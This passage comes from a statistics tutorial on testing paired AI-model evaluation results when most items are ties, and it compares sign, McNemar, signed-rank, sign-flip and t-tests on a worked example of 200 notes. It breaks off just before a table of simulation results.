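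The choice of statistical model matters a lot when most votes are ties. If the 200 results were votes, with 34 for B, 16 for A and 150 ties, counting each tie as half a win would make B 109/91 = 1.2 times as strong as A. The Rao–Kupper model would give 1.5, and Davidson's would give 34/16 = 2.1, because with only two competitors its ratio of strengths doesn't depend on the number of ties. These methods differ in how strongly they count a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, and so do the tests below.

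When the judge is itself an AI model, a tie may come from the judge's bias. Evaluators often show such a judge each pair twice, in both orders, and record a tie if the verdict flips. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, asked 19 models which of two sentences was correct Ukrainian, showing each pair in both orders. Ten of the models picked the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of the pairs, so they were almost always choosing by position. These were mainly small models and models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. With a judge like that, almost every comparison would be recorded as a tie, however different the two models were.

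### Fixing a tolerance in advance

When scores can take many values, exact ties are rare, and an evaluator may prefer to ignore tiny differences. The usual way is to choose a tolerance τ and count an item as a tie when the two scores differ by τ or less.

It is best to choose τ based on how the scores will be used. If a user would correct two drafts in about the same time whenever their scores are within 0.05, a gap of 0.04 should count as a tie. The evaluator can also base τ on noise. If the same model's score on an item typically moves by 0.03 between runs, then with a tolerance below 0.03, many chance differences will count as wins. The evaluator can estimate this variation on a few pilot items that stay out of the final comparison. Either way, the plan should specify τ, any rounding, and whether a gap of exactly τ is a tie before anyone sees the two models' scores.

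That last detail can decide the result. In the five-item example from the previous section, B scores 0.05 higher on four items and 0.60 lower on the fifth. B wins four to one without a tolerance, but a tolerance of 0.05 turns its four wins into ties, so A wins one to zero. A computer may produce a third result because it stores most decimal fractions inexactly. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.45 − 0.40 comes out slightly below 0.05, while 0.55 − 0.50, 0.65 − 0.60 and 0.75 − 0.70 come out slightly above it. A program that compares these differences with 0.05 therefore counts one tie, three wins for B and one loss. Rounding the differences first, or working with whole numbers of facts, avoids this error.

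Half a point is the only meaningful tolerance for the 200 notes, but there are other ways to redefine a win. The p-values below come from the sign test, which is derived in the next part.

| What counts as a win | Wins | Ties | Losses | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 34 | 150 | 16 | 0.015 |
| Finding at least one fact when the other model finds none | 26 | 161 | 13 | 0.053 |
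| Finding both facts when the other model does not | 16 | 174 | 10 | 0.33 |
| A lead of a full point (τ = 0.5) | 8 | 185 | 7 | 1.00 |

Every row would suit some user. The first suits someone who finds every fact useful, and the third suits someone who can't use a date without its amount. But an analyst who looks at all four rows and then publishes the first can't claim a p-value of 0.015, because that p-value is valid only if the analyst would have used the same definition whatever the data looked like. An analyst with no reason to prefer one definition should publish the whole table.

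The choice can even reverse a ranking, as it did for XGBoost when Levtsov and Ustalov's rounding turned its narrow wins into ties.

### The sign test

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. It is one of the oldest statistical tests. John Arbuthnot used the same reasoning in 1710 on London's birth records, which showed more boys than girls in each of 82 years.

For an item drawn at random from the population, let p₊ be the probability that B scores higher, p₋ the probability that A does, and p₀ the probability of a tie. The null hypothesis is that wins and losses are equally likely, p₊ = p₋, and p₀ can take any value.

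Now consider only the non-tied items. The probability that B is the winner on one of them is p₊ / (p₊ + p₋), which is 1/2 under the null hypothesis, whatever the value of p₀. If the items are independent, B's wins among d non-tied items behave like heads in d tosses of a fair coin:

P(W = k) = C(d, k) / 2ᵈ,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the d items B wins.

The p-value adds up the probabilities of all results at least as lopsided as the observed one. For the notes, d is 50 and B has 34 wins. A fair coin gives exactly 34 heads with a probability of 0.00437, 35 heads with 0.00200, 36 with 0.00083, and 37 or more with 0.00047. The total is 0.0077. Doubling it, because a lead of 34 to 16 for A would have been just as striking, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.015. (A one-sided test would skip the doubling. It is only legitimate if the evaluator decided beforehand to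 treat any lead by A as no result.)

There is also a quick approximation. Each non-tied item adds +1 or −1 to W − L, the wins minus the losses, so under the null hypothesis W − L has a mean of 0 and a variance of d = W + L. Therefore

z = (W − L) / √(W + L)

follows roughly a standard normal distribution. For the notes it is 18 / √50 = 2.55, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.011.

The test does not assume a particular shape for the score distribution, so it remains valid for zero-inflated scores. It does assume that the items are independent, which fifty notes written from one template may not be. It tests whether one model wins more often than the other, not whether their average scores differ.

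### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong scores

When every score is 0 or 1, the sign test is usually called McNemar's test, and the non-tied items are called *discordant pairs*. B's lead in accuracy is then (W − L) / n, so the models have equal accuracy in the population exactly when p₊ = p₋. Testing the wins against the losses therefore also tests whether the average scores are equal.

*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, compares it with a Llama model using a test that needs only two counts. For each word, the evaluators record whether each model gives the correct dictionary form. They then count the words that only the new model gets right and the words that exactly one model gets right, and enter both counts into a standard binomial function with a probability of 0.5.

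Small cases can be done by hand. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an example of 20 formal specifications. A repair method gets 8 right that the original method got wrong, and 1 wrong that the original got right. Both methods are right on 7 of the other 11 and wrong on 4. The test treats the 9 disagreements as fair coin tosses, which can come out in 2⁹ = 512 ways. One of these has no tails and nine have exactly one, so the one-sided probability is 10 / 512 and the two-sided p-value is 20 / 512 = 0.039.

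This is the *exact* form of the test. It tends to be too strict because wins come in whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible. With 50 non-tied items, a split of 33 to 17 gives a p-value of 0.033, a split of 32 to 18 gives 0.065, and no split gives a value in between. An evaluator who declares a difference whenever p is below 0.05 will therefore be wrong in only 3.3% of cases where the models are equal, instead of 5%, and will miss some real differences as a result.

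The *mid-p* form reduces the problem by counting only half the probability of the observed result in each tail. The mid-p value is the two-sided exact p-value minus the probability of exactly the observed number of wins. If wins and losses are equal, it is instead 1 minus half that probability. For the notes, it is 0.0153 − 0.0044 = 0.011. The *asymptotic* form is the z formula above, and the *continuity-corrected* form subtracts 1 from the absolute value of W − L before dividing.

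| Form of the test | 34 wins, 16 losses | 26 wins, 13 losses | 8 wins, 1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Mid-p | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Asymptotic | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.016 | 0.055 | 0.046 |

The middle column counts the notes on which only one model found anything, and its exact and mid-p values are on opposite sides of 0.05. The same can happen on much larger test sets. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compares Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The gap of 0.46 percentage points has an asymptotic p-value of 0.049 and an exact one of 0.054. These figures imply that the models differed in correctness on only about 546 questions, split roughly 296 to 250. P-values this close shouldn't lead to different conclusions, but on a leaderboard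 that stars significant results, the choice between them would decide whether this gap gets a star.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each form of the McNemar test wrongly finds a difference at the 5% level. They covered 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and association between the paired results, with 10 to 100 pairs. The error rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test and 3.5% for the mid-p test, and neither exceeded 5% in any combination. The asymptotic test averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never went above 5.4%. Because the exact test is more conservative, it needed 49 pairs on average to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 percentage points, against 43 for mid-p.

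They advise against ever using either the exact or the continuity-corrected form. The case against the continuity correction is stronger, because the corrected form only approximates the exact test, which any computer can now calculate. Even so, Babarytskyi and colleagues used the correction in late 2026 to compare language models.

The exact test is easier to defend because its error rate can never exceed 5%, a guarantee the mid-p test lacks. If exactly 50 notes were always non-tied, the mid-p test would accept a 32 to 18 split as significant, with a mid-p value of 0.049, even though a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 6.5% of the time. Fagerland and colleagues found no violations of the 5% limit because the number of non-tied pairs varies from sample to sample, so strict and lenient cases average out. Either test is reasonable if the evaluator chooses it in advance. In Kotawala's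 simulations with 500 items, designed to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the exact test typically detected it 76% of the time and the mid-p test 79%.

### Whether to drop the ties or split them

The sign test drops the 150 ties, so its p-value of 0.015 would be the same with any number of them. A University of Minnesota course page objects to this practice. In its example, 21 of 25 differences are positive, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.00046. An analyst who drops ties would get the same p-value after adding a million tied pairs. The page calls this "honest cheating" and suggests that people like dropping ties because it produces significant results more often.

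Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, an influential guide to testing in machine learning, also recommends keeping the ties. Because ties support the null hypothesis, he argues, the analyst should split them evenly between the two models, leaving one out if their number is odd. For the notes, each model gets 75 of the 150 ties, which gives B 109 "wins" out of 200. Under Demšar's normal approximation, the number of heads in 200 fair tosses has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √200 / 2 = 7.07, so z is 9 / 7.07 = 1.27 and the p-value is 0.20. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.23.

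So B's lead is fairly convincing if the analyst drops the ties and unremarkable if the analyst splits them. Splitting adds 75 to both sides, which leaves W − L at 18 but increases the chance variation that the analyst expects. Demšar's formula treats all 200 notes as coin tosses, which would give W − L a standard deviation of √200 = 14.1. But a tie always contributes half a win to each side, so it adds no variation. The 50 non-tied notes alone give a standard deviation of √50 = 7.07, half as large.

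Splitting the ties divides z by √(n / d), where n is the number of items and d the number of non-tied ones. If only a few items tie, the divisor is close to 1 and the choice hardly matters. With three-quarters of the notes tied, the divisor is 2, and B would need to win 39 of the 50 non-tied notes to reach significance, instead of 33. Fifty tosses of a fair coin produce a split of at least 39 to 11 about once in 11,000 tries, so the test's actual error rate is about 0.01% rather than the nominal 5%.

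The problem gets worse as ties accumulate. Suppose B had won all 50 of the non-tied notes. Adding 451 notes that neither model could read would bring the total to 651 and lower z to 50 / √651, just below the 1.96 needed for significance. Fifty wins and no losses would then count as consistent with chance. This is a serious defect on benchmarks where the models fail most items.

Statisticians have long disagreed about how to handle ties. According to Bian and colleagues, Dixon and Mood recommended splitting them evenly in 1946 and noted that this made the test a little stricter than its stated level. Many textbooks later preferred to drop ties because splitting them made real differences harder to detect. In 1955 Putter proposed dividing W − L by √(W + L), the z formula given above. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, argued that in large samples Putter's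 one-sided test is uniformly most powerful, meaning that no other valid test is better at detecting any real difference. Irle and Klosener (1980), in *Note on the Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, corrected him and showed that for certain hypotheses no such test exists.

Coakley and Heise reviewed the many versions of the sign test in 1996 and proposed a one-sided test that credits two-thirds of the ties to the side the analyst expects to win. In a later correction with Wittkowski, they found this test biased and replaced the two-thirds with a half, which makes it the same as Putter's test. An even split with the correct standard deviation therefore gives the same answer as dropping the ties, apart from the approximation. The error in the p-value of 0.20 comes from the standard deviation, not from splitting the ties.

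Bian and colleagues proposed the *trinomial test* to try to get more information from ties. It also uses W − L, but calculates the distribution of W − L over all n items, using the observed share of ties as the probability of a tie. With ten items and a one-sided 5% level, it rejects the null hypothesis in two cases where the sign test doesn't: 6 wins, 3 ties and 1 loss, and 4 wins, 6 ties and no losses. Both have a sign-test p-value of 0.0625, so the trinomial test's advantage comes mainly from the sign test being too strict in small samples. In a simulation where B won 40% of ten items, tied 50% and lost 10%, the trinomial test detected the difference 31% of the time, compared with 19% for the sign test.

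They also claim a substantial advantage in large samples, but their proof covers only cases where both tests have less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference. On the notes the advantage is negligible. The trinomial p-value is about 0.013, against 0.015 for the sign test. The two are close because the expected variance of W − L is 200 × 0.25 = 50 in both tests.

None of this answers the objection about the million ties, which is about the hypothesis. The objection, from the Minnesota page, calls for a test of whether the *median* difference is zero. Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019) develop one in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*, and Randles had written about the role of ties, or "neutral responses", in 2001. The 2019 paper gives the example of 20 patients who took a drug. Their heart rate rose in 15 cases, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 2. If the analyst drops the patients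 with no change (the zeros), the p-value is 0.0075 however many there are. In the median test, it is 0.022 with two zeros and 0.57 with twelve, because with twelve only half of the patients (15 of 30) would show a rise.

Dey and colleagues think the median is the better target in most applications, but they let the researcher choose between asking what a typical response is and asking which direction of change is more common. Zeros are relevant only to the first question.

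| Treatment of the 150 ties | What the analyst tests | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them: 34 of 50 | Wins and losses are equally likely | 0.015 |
| Split them, with the correct standard deviation | The same | 0.011 |
| Trinomial test | The same | 0.013 |
| Split them, as if every note were a coin toss: 109 of 200 | The same, but far too strictly | 0.20 |
| Median test | The typical difference is zero | about 1 |

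The median test doesn't help with the notes, because three-quarters of the differences are zero. The median would be zero even if B had won all 50 other comparisons. Someone choosing between the two models should drop the ties, because they want to know which model wins more often when the choice matters.

The objection is still valid as a warning about reporting. Babarytskyi and colleagues write that pairs on which both sides agree "carry no information about a difference". This is true of the direction of the difference but not its size. With a million more ties, B's 34 wins against 16 losses would be equally good evidence that B is the better model, but the difference would be too small to matter. The p-value should therefore always appear next to the full count of 34 wins, 150 ties and 16 losses.

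### Demšar's fourteen data sets

Demšar's advice is less odd in its original setting. His items are whole data sets, usually fewer than 30, and the scores have several decimals, so there are few ties. His example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 data sets. C4.5 has a setting for the minimum number of training examples in a leaf, an end point of the tree. One version sets this minimum to zero, and the other tunes it. The score is AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. The tuned version wins on 10 data sets, ties on 2 and loses on 2.

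Splitting the ties gives 11 wins out of 14. Demšar reports p < 0.05 because his table of critical values lists 11 wins as enough for significance at the 5% level in a two-tailed test. However, the exact p-value is slightly above 0.05. Of the 16,384 possible sequences of 14 coin tosses, 364 + 91 + 14 + 1 = 470 have 11 or more heads, which gives a one-sided probability of 0.029 and a two-sided p-value of 0.057. The tuned version would have needed 12 wins, for which p is 0.013.

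The problem is that the table's 5% values for 5 to 22 data sets are those of a *one*-sided test. For example, its first entry lists five wins out of five as significant, but the two-sided p-value for that result is 2 / 32 = 0.0625. Anyone who has used the table for a two-sided test should recalculate results that only just reached the critical value.

Dropping the two ties instead leaves 10 wins out of 12 and a p-value of 2 × 79 / 4,096 = 0.039. So Demšar's conclusion survives under the treatment of ties that he rejects and narrowly fails under his own. (His preferred test for such data is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes account of the sizes of the differences and has its own problem with zeros.)

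Demšar has a stronger argument against a common refinement of the win count. Some researchers run a separate significance test on each data set and count only the significant wins and losses, because the others might be random. Suppose, Demšar says, that one algorithm beats another on all 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Chance could explain any one of those wins but could not plausibly explain all of them, since a fair coin would land heads 1,000 times in a row with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Counting only significant wins would ignore this evidence and record no wins for either algorithm.

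Counting only significant differences wastes evidence in less extreme cases too. Suppose B is slightly better than A on each of 20 data sets, by an amount that a single test has a 30% chance of detecting. B will then come out ahead on 18 or 19 of them, but significantly ahead on only about six. The p-value is 0.0004 for 18 wins to 2, using all the results, but 0.031 for six wins to none, using only the significant ones. An evaluator who runs each model many times on every note could test each note separately, and may be tempted to apply the same filter there. A tolerance based on what matters to the user is easier to justify, because it sets aside differences that would be unimportant even if they were certain.

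## Testing the sizes of the differences: signed ranks, sign flips and the paired t-test

The sign test gave B's lead on the 200 notes a p-value of 0.015, but it ignores the size of each gap. B leads 26 to 9 on the half-point gaps but only 8 to 7 on the full-point gaps, so any test that gives the full-point gaps more weight will give weaker evidence for B.

How much less depends on a single number. Suppose a full-point gap counts r times as much as a half-point gap. B is 17 ahead on the half-point gaps and 1 ahead on the full-point gaps, so its weighted lead is 17 + r. If each gap were equally likely to favor either model, that lead would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 35 + 15r², because there are 35 gaps of one size and 15 of the other. Dividing the lead by its standard deviation gives

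z = (17 + r) / √(35 + 15r²).

The sign test has r = 1 and z = 2.55. On the notes, several of the tests below reduce to this formula with a different r, although they look quite different in textbooks.

### Ranking the gaps

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which dates from 1945, replaces the size of each difference with its rank. The analyst drops the zeros, ranks the remaining differences from smallest to largest without regard to sign, and adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. Differences of equal size each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill.

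On the notes, the 35 half-point gaps occupy ranks 1 to 35, so each gets rank 18. The 15 full-point gaps occupy ranks 36 to 50, so each gets rank 43. The rank sums are

- wins: 26 × 18 + 8 × 43 = 812
- losses: 9 × 18 + 7 × 43 = 463.

The difference is 349. Under the null hypothesis each rank is equally likely to belong to a win or a loss, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the squared ranks, 35 × 18² + 15 × 43² = 39,075. The standard deviation is 197.7, which gives z = 1.77 and a p-value of 0.077. (The exact calculation, over all possible signs of the 50 gaps, gives 0.078.)

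Here r is 43 / 18 = 2.39. A full-point gap is twice as large as a half-point gap, but the test gives it more than twice the weight, because the test uses the order of the sizes and a gap's rank depends on how many other gaps are smaller. The weights therefore change with the mix of gaps in the data. With 15 half-point gaps and 35 full-point ones, the ranks would have been 8 and 33, and r would have been above 4.

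### Three ways to treat the zeros

Dropping the zeros can have absurd results, such as the evidence for a positive difference looking stronger after every difference is lowered. The statistician John Pratt gave an example in 1959 with thirteen differences: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. Without the zero, the only loss has rank 12, and the one-sided p-value for a positive difference is 0.017. Lowering all thirteen differences by 0.5 turns the zero into a small loss with rank 1 and moves the large loss up to rank 13, and the p-value falls to 0.013.

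Pratt's solution was to include the zeros in the ranking and drop them only afterwards. The 150 ties then use up ranks 1 to 150. Each half-point gap gets rank 168 and each full-point gap rank 193, and the rank sums are

- wins: 26 × 168 + 8 × 193 = 5,912
- losses: 9 × 168 + 7 × 193 = 2,863.

The difference of 3,049 has a standard deviation of 1,243.6 under the null hypothesis, so z is 2.45 and the p-value is 0.014. This is close to the result of the sign test because the zeros bring the ratio of the two ranks closer to 1. The ranks are 25 apart whether the analyst drops the zeros first (18 and 43) or keeps them (168 and 193), but keeping them raises both ranks and so shrinks their ratio from 2.39 to 1.15. With 10,000 ties the ratio would be 1.0025. When most differences are zero, the sizes of the gaps therefore have little effect on Pratt's version, which is almost a sign test.

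In Pratt's version, adding ties strengthens the case for B, even though ties are supposed to be neutral or to favor the null hypothesis. With only the 50 non-tied notes, the p-value would be 0.077. Adding 20 notes that neither model can read lowers it to 0.033, and adding 150 lowers it to 0.014. This happens because the ties shift weight toward the half-point gaps, where B does well. If B's advantage had been in the full-point gaps, adding ties would have weakened the case for B.

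A third method splits the zeros' ranks evenly between the two sides, as Demšar recommends. The ranks from 1 to 150 add up to 11,325, so each side gets another 5,662.5, for totals of 11,574.5 and 8,525.5. Demšar's formula compares the smaller total with a mean of n(n + 1)/4 = 10,050 and a standard deviation of √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24) = 819.6. This gives z = 1.86 and a p-value of 0.063.

Demšar's standard deviation is too large, as the sign test's is when ties are split. Using only the non-tied notes gives a standard deviation of 621.8 and a z of 2.45, the same as in Pratt's method. The common correction for tied ranks removes only part of the excess and lowers the p-value to 0.049, which moves it below the usual 0.05 threshold.

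Conover found examples where dropping the zeros is better at detecting real differences and others where keeping them is. Pratt's method avoids the paradox, but on zero-inflated scores it gives large gaps barely more weight than small ones, even though that extra weight is a reason to choose a signed-rank test.

### What common software does

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, offers all three methods and drops the zeros by default. The documentation for an older release calls Pratt's method "more conservative", but Pratt's method gives the smaller p-value on the notes. JMP, a commercial statistics program, uses Pratt's method.

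R, a programming language that many statisticians use, is changing its method, which was to delete zeros before ranking. In *feature and bug in wilcox.test*, Scholz asked R's developers for an option to remove zeros after ranking, which Scholz says Lehmann prefers in a standard textbook. According to the R Project's manual page for the function, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, R keeps the zeros in exact p-values from version 4.6.0 and in approximate ones from version 4.7.0. By default, R calculates an exact p-value for fewer than 50 values and uses the normal approximation for larger samples, so version 4.6 keeps the zeros with 49 items but not with 50. The same command on the 200 notes should therefore give a p-value of about 0.08 in version 4.6 and 0.014 in version 4.7.

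Equal gaps cause a separate problem. The R Project (2026) announced in March that its function can now do exact calculations when some gaps are the same size. SciPy warns that its "exact" method is no longer exact if there are zeros or equal gaps, and suggests a permutation test (explained below). Removing the ties by hand and then using a method for 50 gaps of different sizes would give a p-value of about 0.09.

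Rounding errors can also make equal differences come out unequal. An example in the R manual compares scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. All three differences should be 0.1, but the computer stores slightly different numbers and may give them different ranks. The manual recommends rounding the differences before ranking them. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 don't have this problem because a computer can store them exactly.

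Many papers don't state which method they used. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested three models on 53 linguistics puzzles, before and after removing one of the examples needed to solve them. They used the Wilcoxon test on the puzzle scores because they could not assume that the differences were normally distributed. The p-values were 0.42 for GPT-5.4, 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.005 for Gemini 3 Flash. At least 11 of Gemini's 53 differences were exactly zero, and the paper gives no rule for handling them, so a reader who wants to reproduce the 0.005 has to guess the method or run the paper's code. A McNemar test on the individual questions gave Gemini a p-value of 0.002, so the finding doesn't depend on the Wilcoxon test alone, although questions from the same puzzle may not be independent.

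### What a signed-rank test assumes

The null hypothesis is that the differences are *symmetric* about zero, so a lead of any given size is equally likely for either model. This is true if the two models are interchangeable, but it can be false even when their average scores are the same.

Suppose that on another 200 notes B wins 40 by half a point, loses 20 by a full point and ties the other 140. B gains 20 points and loses 20, so the averages are equal. If the analyst drops the zeros, the ranks sum to 820 for the wins and 1,010 for the losses, which slightly favors A (p = 0.47). Pratt's method favors B (p = 0.049). On 2,000 notes with the same proportions, dropping the zeros would significantly favor A (p = 0.014), while Pratt's method would favor B with z = 6.2. Rejecting symmetry would be correct in both cases, but interpreting either result as a difference in averages would be wrong.

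The signed-rank test is not in general a test of medians either. The median difference is zero in this example and on the original notes. The R manual describes the estimate that goes with the test as the *pseudomedian*, the median of the average of two differences drawn independently. The pseudomedian is also zero on the original notes, because two such differences are both zero 56% of the time.

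Textbooks often treat the test as one of means or medians by assuming that the differences are symmetric about some center, which may not be zero. The mean, median and pseudomedian are then equal. But zero-inflated differences can't be symmetric about any center except zero. If 75% of the differences are exactly zero, symmetry about 0.05 would require another 75% to be exactly 0.10, which is impossible.

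The test also requires differences whose sizes can be compared, so essay ratings from 1 to 5 cause the same problem for it as they do for an average.

### Flipping the signs

A *sign-flip permutation test* uses the average difference instead of ranks. If the two models' scores on a note are interchangeable, a difference of +0.5 could just as easily have been −0.5. The analyst randomly keeps or flips the sign of each difference, calculates the average, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed 0.0475.

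*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that includes this test. The library tries every combination of signs for up to 12 items and a random sample of combinations for larger sets. The 50 non-tied notes have 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations, but the gaps have only two sizes, so we only need to count how many of each size favor B. There are 36 × 16 = 576 possible pairs of counts, and weighting each pair by its probability gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.064.

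Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so the 150 ties don't affect this p-value and need no special rule. A full-point gap has twice the weight of a half-point gap, so r = 2 and z = 1.95. The normal approximation gives 0.051. The exact value is higher because about 2.5% of all flips produce a lead of exactly the observed size for one model or the other, and the exact test counts all of these toward the p-value. The mid-p method counts half of them and gives 0.052.

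The exact guarantee requires the models to be interchangeable on each note, a stronger condition than equal averages, but in large samples the sign-flip test also works well as a test of averages. In the example with 40 half-point wins and 20 full-point losses, the observed total is zero, so every random flip gives a total at least as extreme and the p-value is 1. If some notes share a template, the analyst should flip the signs of all their differences together.

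A random sample of flips limits how small the p-value can be. With 9,999 flips, the smallest value is 1 / 10,000, since the usual calculation counts the observed data as one more arrangement. Chandrahas's case study seems to have reached such a limit. It compares nine models from 2024 or earlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, using only their published accuracy. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant after a correction for all 36 comparisons. The other five all had a corrected p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 × 1 / 10,000. These identical values don't mean that the evidence was equally strong for all five gaps.

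That study could not use sign flips because the individual answers were not public. Chandrahas instead reconstructed lists of right and wrong answers to match each model's accuracy, then shuffled the answers between models as if they were unpaired. A paired test would usually have been more likely to detect the three small gaps, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

### The paired t-test

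The *paired t-test* divides the average difference by its standard error, which is 0.0242 for the notes:

t = 0.0475 / 0.0242 = 1.96.

The analyst compares this with a t distribution with n − 1 = 199 degrees of freedom, which has slightly wider tails than the normal distribution because the standard error is estimated. The p-value is 0.051. The normal distribution would give 0.0496.

The paired t-test requires the average difference to be approximately normal over repeated samples of notes, which is reasonable with 50 notes and gaps of at most one point. The scores themselves don't have to be normally distributed. The ties hardly affect the result, since dropping them raises the average difference to 0.19 and the standard error to 0.0946 but leaves the p-value at 0.050.

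Whether the t-test is safe to use depends on the number of non-tied items, not the total. Suppose B had won five notes by half a point, lost none and tied the other 195. The t-test would give a p-value of 0.025. The exact sign-flip test would give 0.063, because five fair coin tosses all come out the same way 2 times in 32. With so few non-tied items, the sign-flip test is the better choice, even with 200 notes in total.

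### Swapping outputs for a pooled score

The sign-flip idea also works for pooled scores if the analyst swaps whole outputs instead of flipping differences. The swap is needed because a pooled score is not an equally weighted average of item scores, and pooled F1 is not a sum at all. For each note, the analyst tosses a coin to decide whether to exchange A's counts of correct, wrong and missed facts with B's. After doing this for every note, the analyst adds up the counts, recalculates both pooled scores and records the difference. In language processing, people often call this *approximate randomization*.

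The earlier example with one long note shows why the swap has to be made note by note. Swapping individual facts would hide how much the pooled result depends on that note. A was 25 facts ahead on it and six ahead over all 201 notes. Each random swap gives the 25-fact advantage to one model or the other, and the short notes rarely reduce the overall gap to less than six facts. About 98% of swaps therefore produce a pooled gap at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.98. These notes provide no evidence that A's pooled lead would hold up on new ones.

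Notes that look like ties can affect a test of pooled F1. In an earlier example, B reported two wrong facts on each of the 123 notes where it found nothing correct, while A reported nothing when it had no answer. On 110 of those notes, A found nothing either. Both models have an F1 of zero on these 110 notes, so a test of per-item F1 ignores them. But B's 220 wrong facts on them count in the pooled scores, and swapping the models' outputs on a note moves two of those wrong facts to A. In a swap test of pooled F1, A's lead of 0.397 to 0.309 has a p-value below 0.01, even though the per-item averages favor B.

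### Separating any success from full success

A score that is zero for many notes reflects both the ability to find anything in a note and the ability to find the rest after finding something. A *two-part analysis* tests them separately.

| Part | Notes | B better | Same | A better | Exact sign-test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding at least one fact | 200 | 26 | 161 | 13 | 0.053 |
| Score where both models found something | 51 | 8 | 40 | 3 | 0.23 |

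B's total lead is 9.5 points. Of these, 7 come from the 39 notes where only one model found anything, on which B earned 17 points and A earned 10. The other 2.5 come from the 51 notes where both found something. Most of B's lead therefore comes from finding something in notes where A finds nothing, which matters if, for example, a person will check any note that has at least one extracted fact.

The second part compares only the 51 notes on which both models found at least one fact. It leaves out, for example, the 8 notes on which B found both facts and A found neither. Notes selected this way are also probably easier than average. B's 8 to 3 lead is therefore evidence only about notes of this kind.

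Comparing each model's average over its *own* successes would be worse, because it would penalize B for succeeding on more notes. A averages 0.773 over the 64 notes where it found something, and B averages 0.766 over 77 notes, so A seems slightly better. But on the 51 notes they share, B averages 0.824 and A averages 0.775. B's own average is lower because it also includes 26 notes where A found nothing and B usually found only one fact.

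Two tests also give two chances of a significant result. An analyst who wants a single p-value can square the z values of the two parts, add them, and compare the sum with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum is 4.33 + 2.27 = 6.61, which gives a p-value of 0.037. This tests whether the models differ on either part. The p-value would be just as small if B were better at finding something and A were equally far ahead on the shared notes, so it doesn't show which model is better overall.

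### One table, many p-values

| Test on the 200 notes | r | Two-sided p | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test, exact | 1 | 0.015 | Does one model win more often when they differ? |
| Signed ranks, zeros kept (Pratt) | 1.15 | 0.014 | Are the differences lopsided, with all gaps weighted almost equally? |
| Signed ranks, zeros split (Demšar) | 1.15 | 0.063 | The same, but with too large a standard deviation |
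| Sign flips, exact | 2 | 0.064 | Are the models interchangeable, judging by the average difference? |
| Paired t-test | 2 | 0.051 | Are the average scores different? |
| Signed ranks, zeros dropped | 2.39 | 0.077 | Are the non-tied differences lopsided, with larger gaps ranked higher? |
| Two parts combined | – | 0.037 | Do the models differ in finding anything, or in their scores when both do? |

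Each of these p-values is reasonable for the hypothesis it tests, except Demšar's, which is based on a miscalculation of the chance variation. The data provide fairly good evidence that B wins more often than A and weaker evidence that its average is higher. These conclusions are compatible because B's extra wins are mostly on items where the two scores differ only slightly.

As with the definition of a win, the plan should specify the test, the metric, the treatment of zeros and whether the test is two-sided before anyone sees the scores. For the signed-rank test, it should also specify the software version. The choice of metric can change the p-value. If neither model reports wrong facts and the evaluator scores the notes by F1 instead of recall, the first fact in a note is worth 2/3 and the second 1/3. The t-test's p-value then drops from 0.051 to 0.039, with no change in either model's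 output.

Evaluators should choose the test based on the quantity they want to measure. Those interested in the item average should use the t-test or the sign-flip test, and those who want to know which model wins more often should use the sign test. Users of the notes probably have no question that a signed-rank test would answer better than these tests.

### What simulations found for small test sets

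*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) recommends the Wilcoxon test for most scores that aren't simply right or wrong. Its recommendations are for sets of 15 to 100 items and are based on a large set of simulations. The paper also introduces evalstats, a Python package that automatically chooses statistical methods for AI evaluations.

Arawjo simulated three types of score: right or wrong, continuous between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. For each type, the simulations covered many shapes of distribution and seven levels of similarity between the two models' scores on the same item. The models were equally good in some simulations and differed by 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations in others. (B's lead on the notes is smaller, at about 0.12 standard deviations.) Each combination ran 300 times. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark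 results, and created a "no difference" condition by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each item.

The table shows average false alarm rates and average power for the simulated scores, as percentages. The false alarm rate is how often a test found a difference between equal models at the 5% level, and power is how often it detected a real difference.

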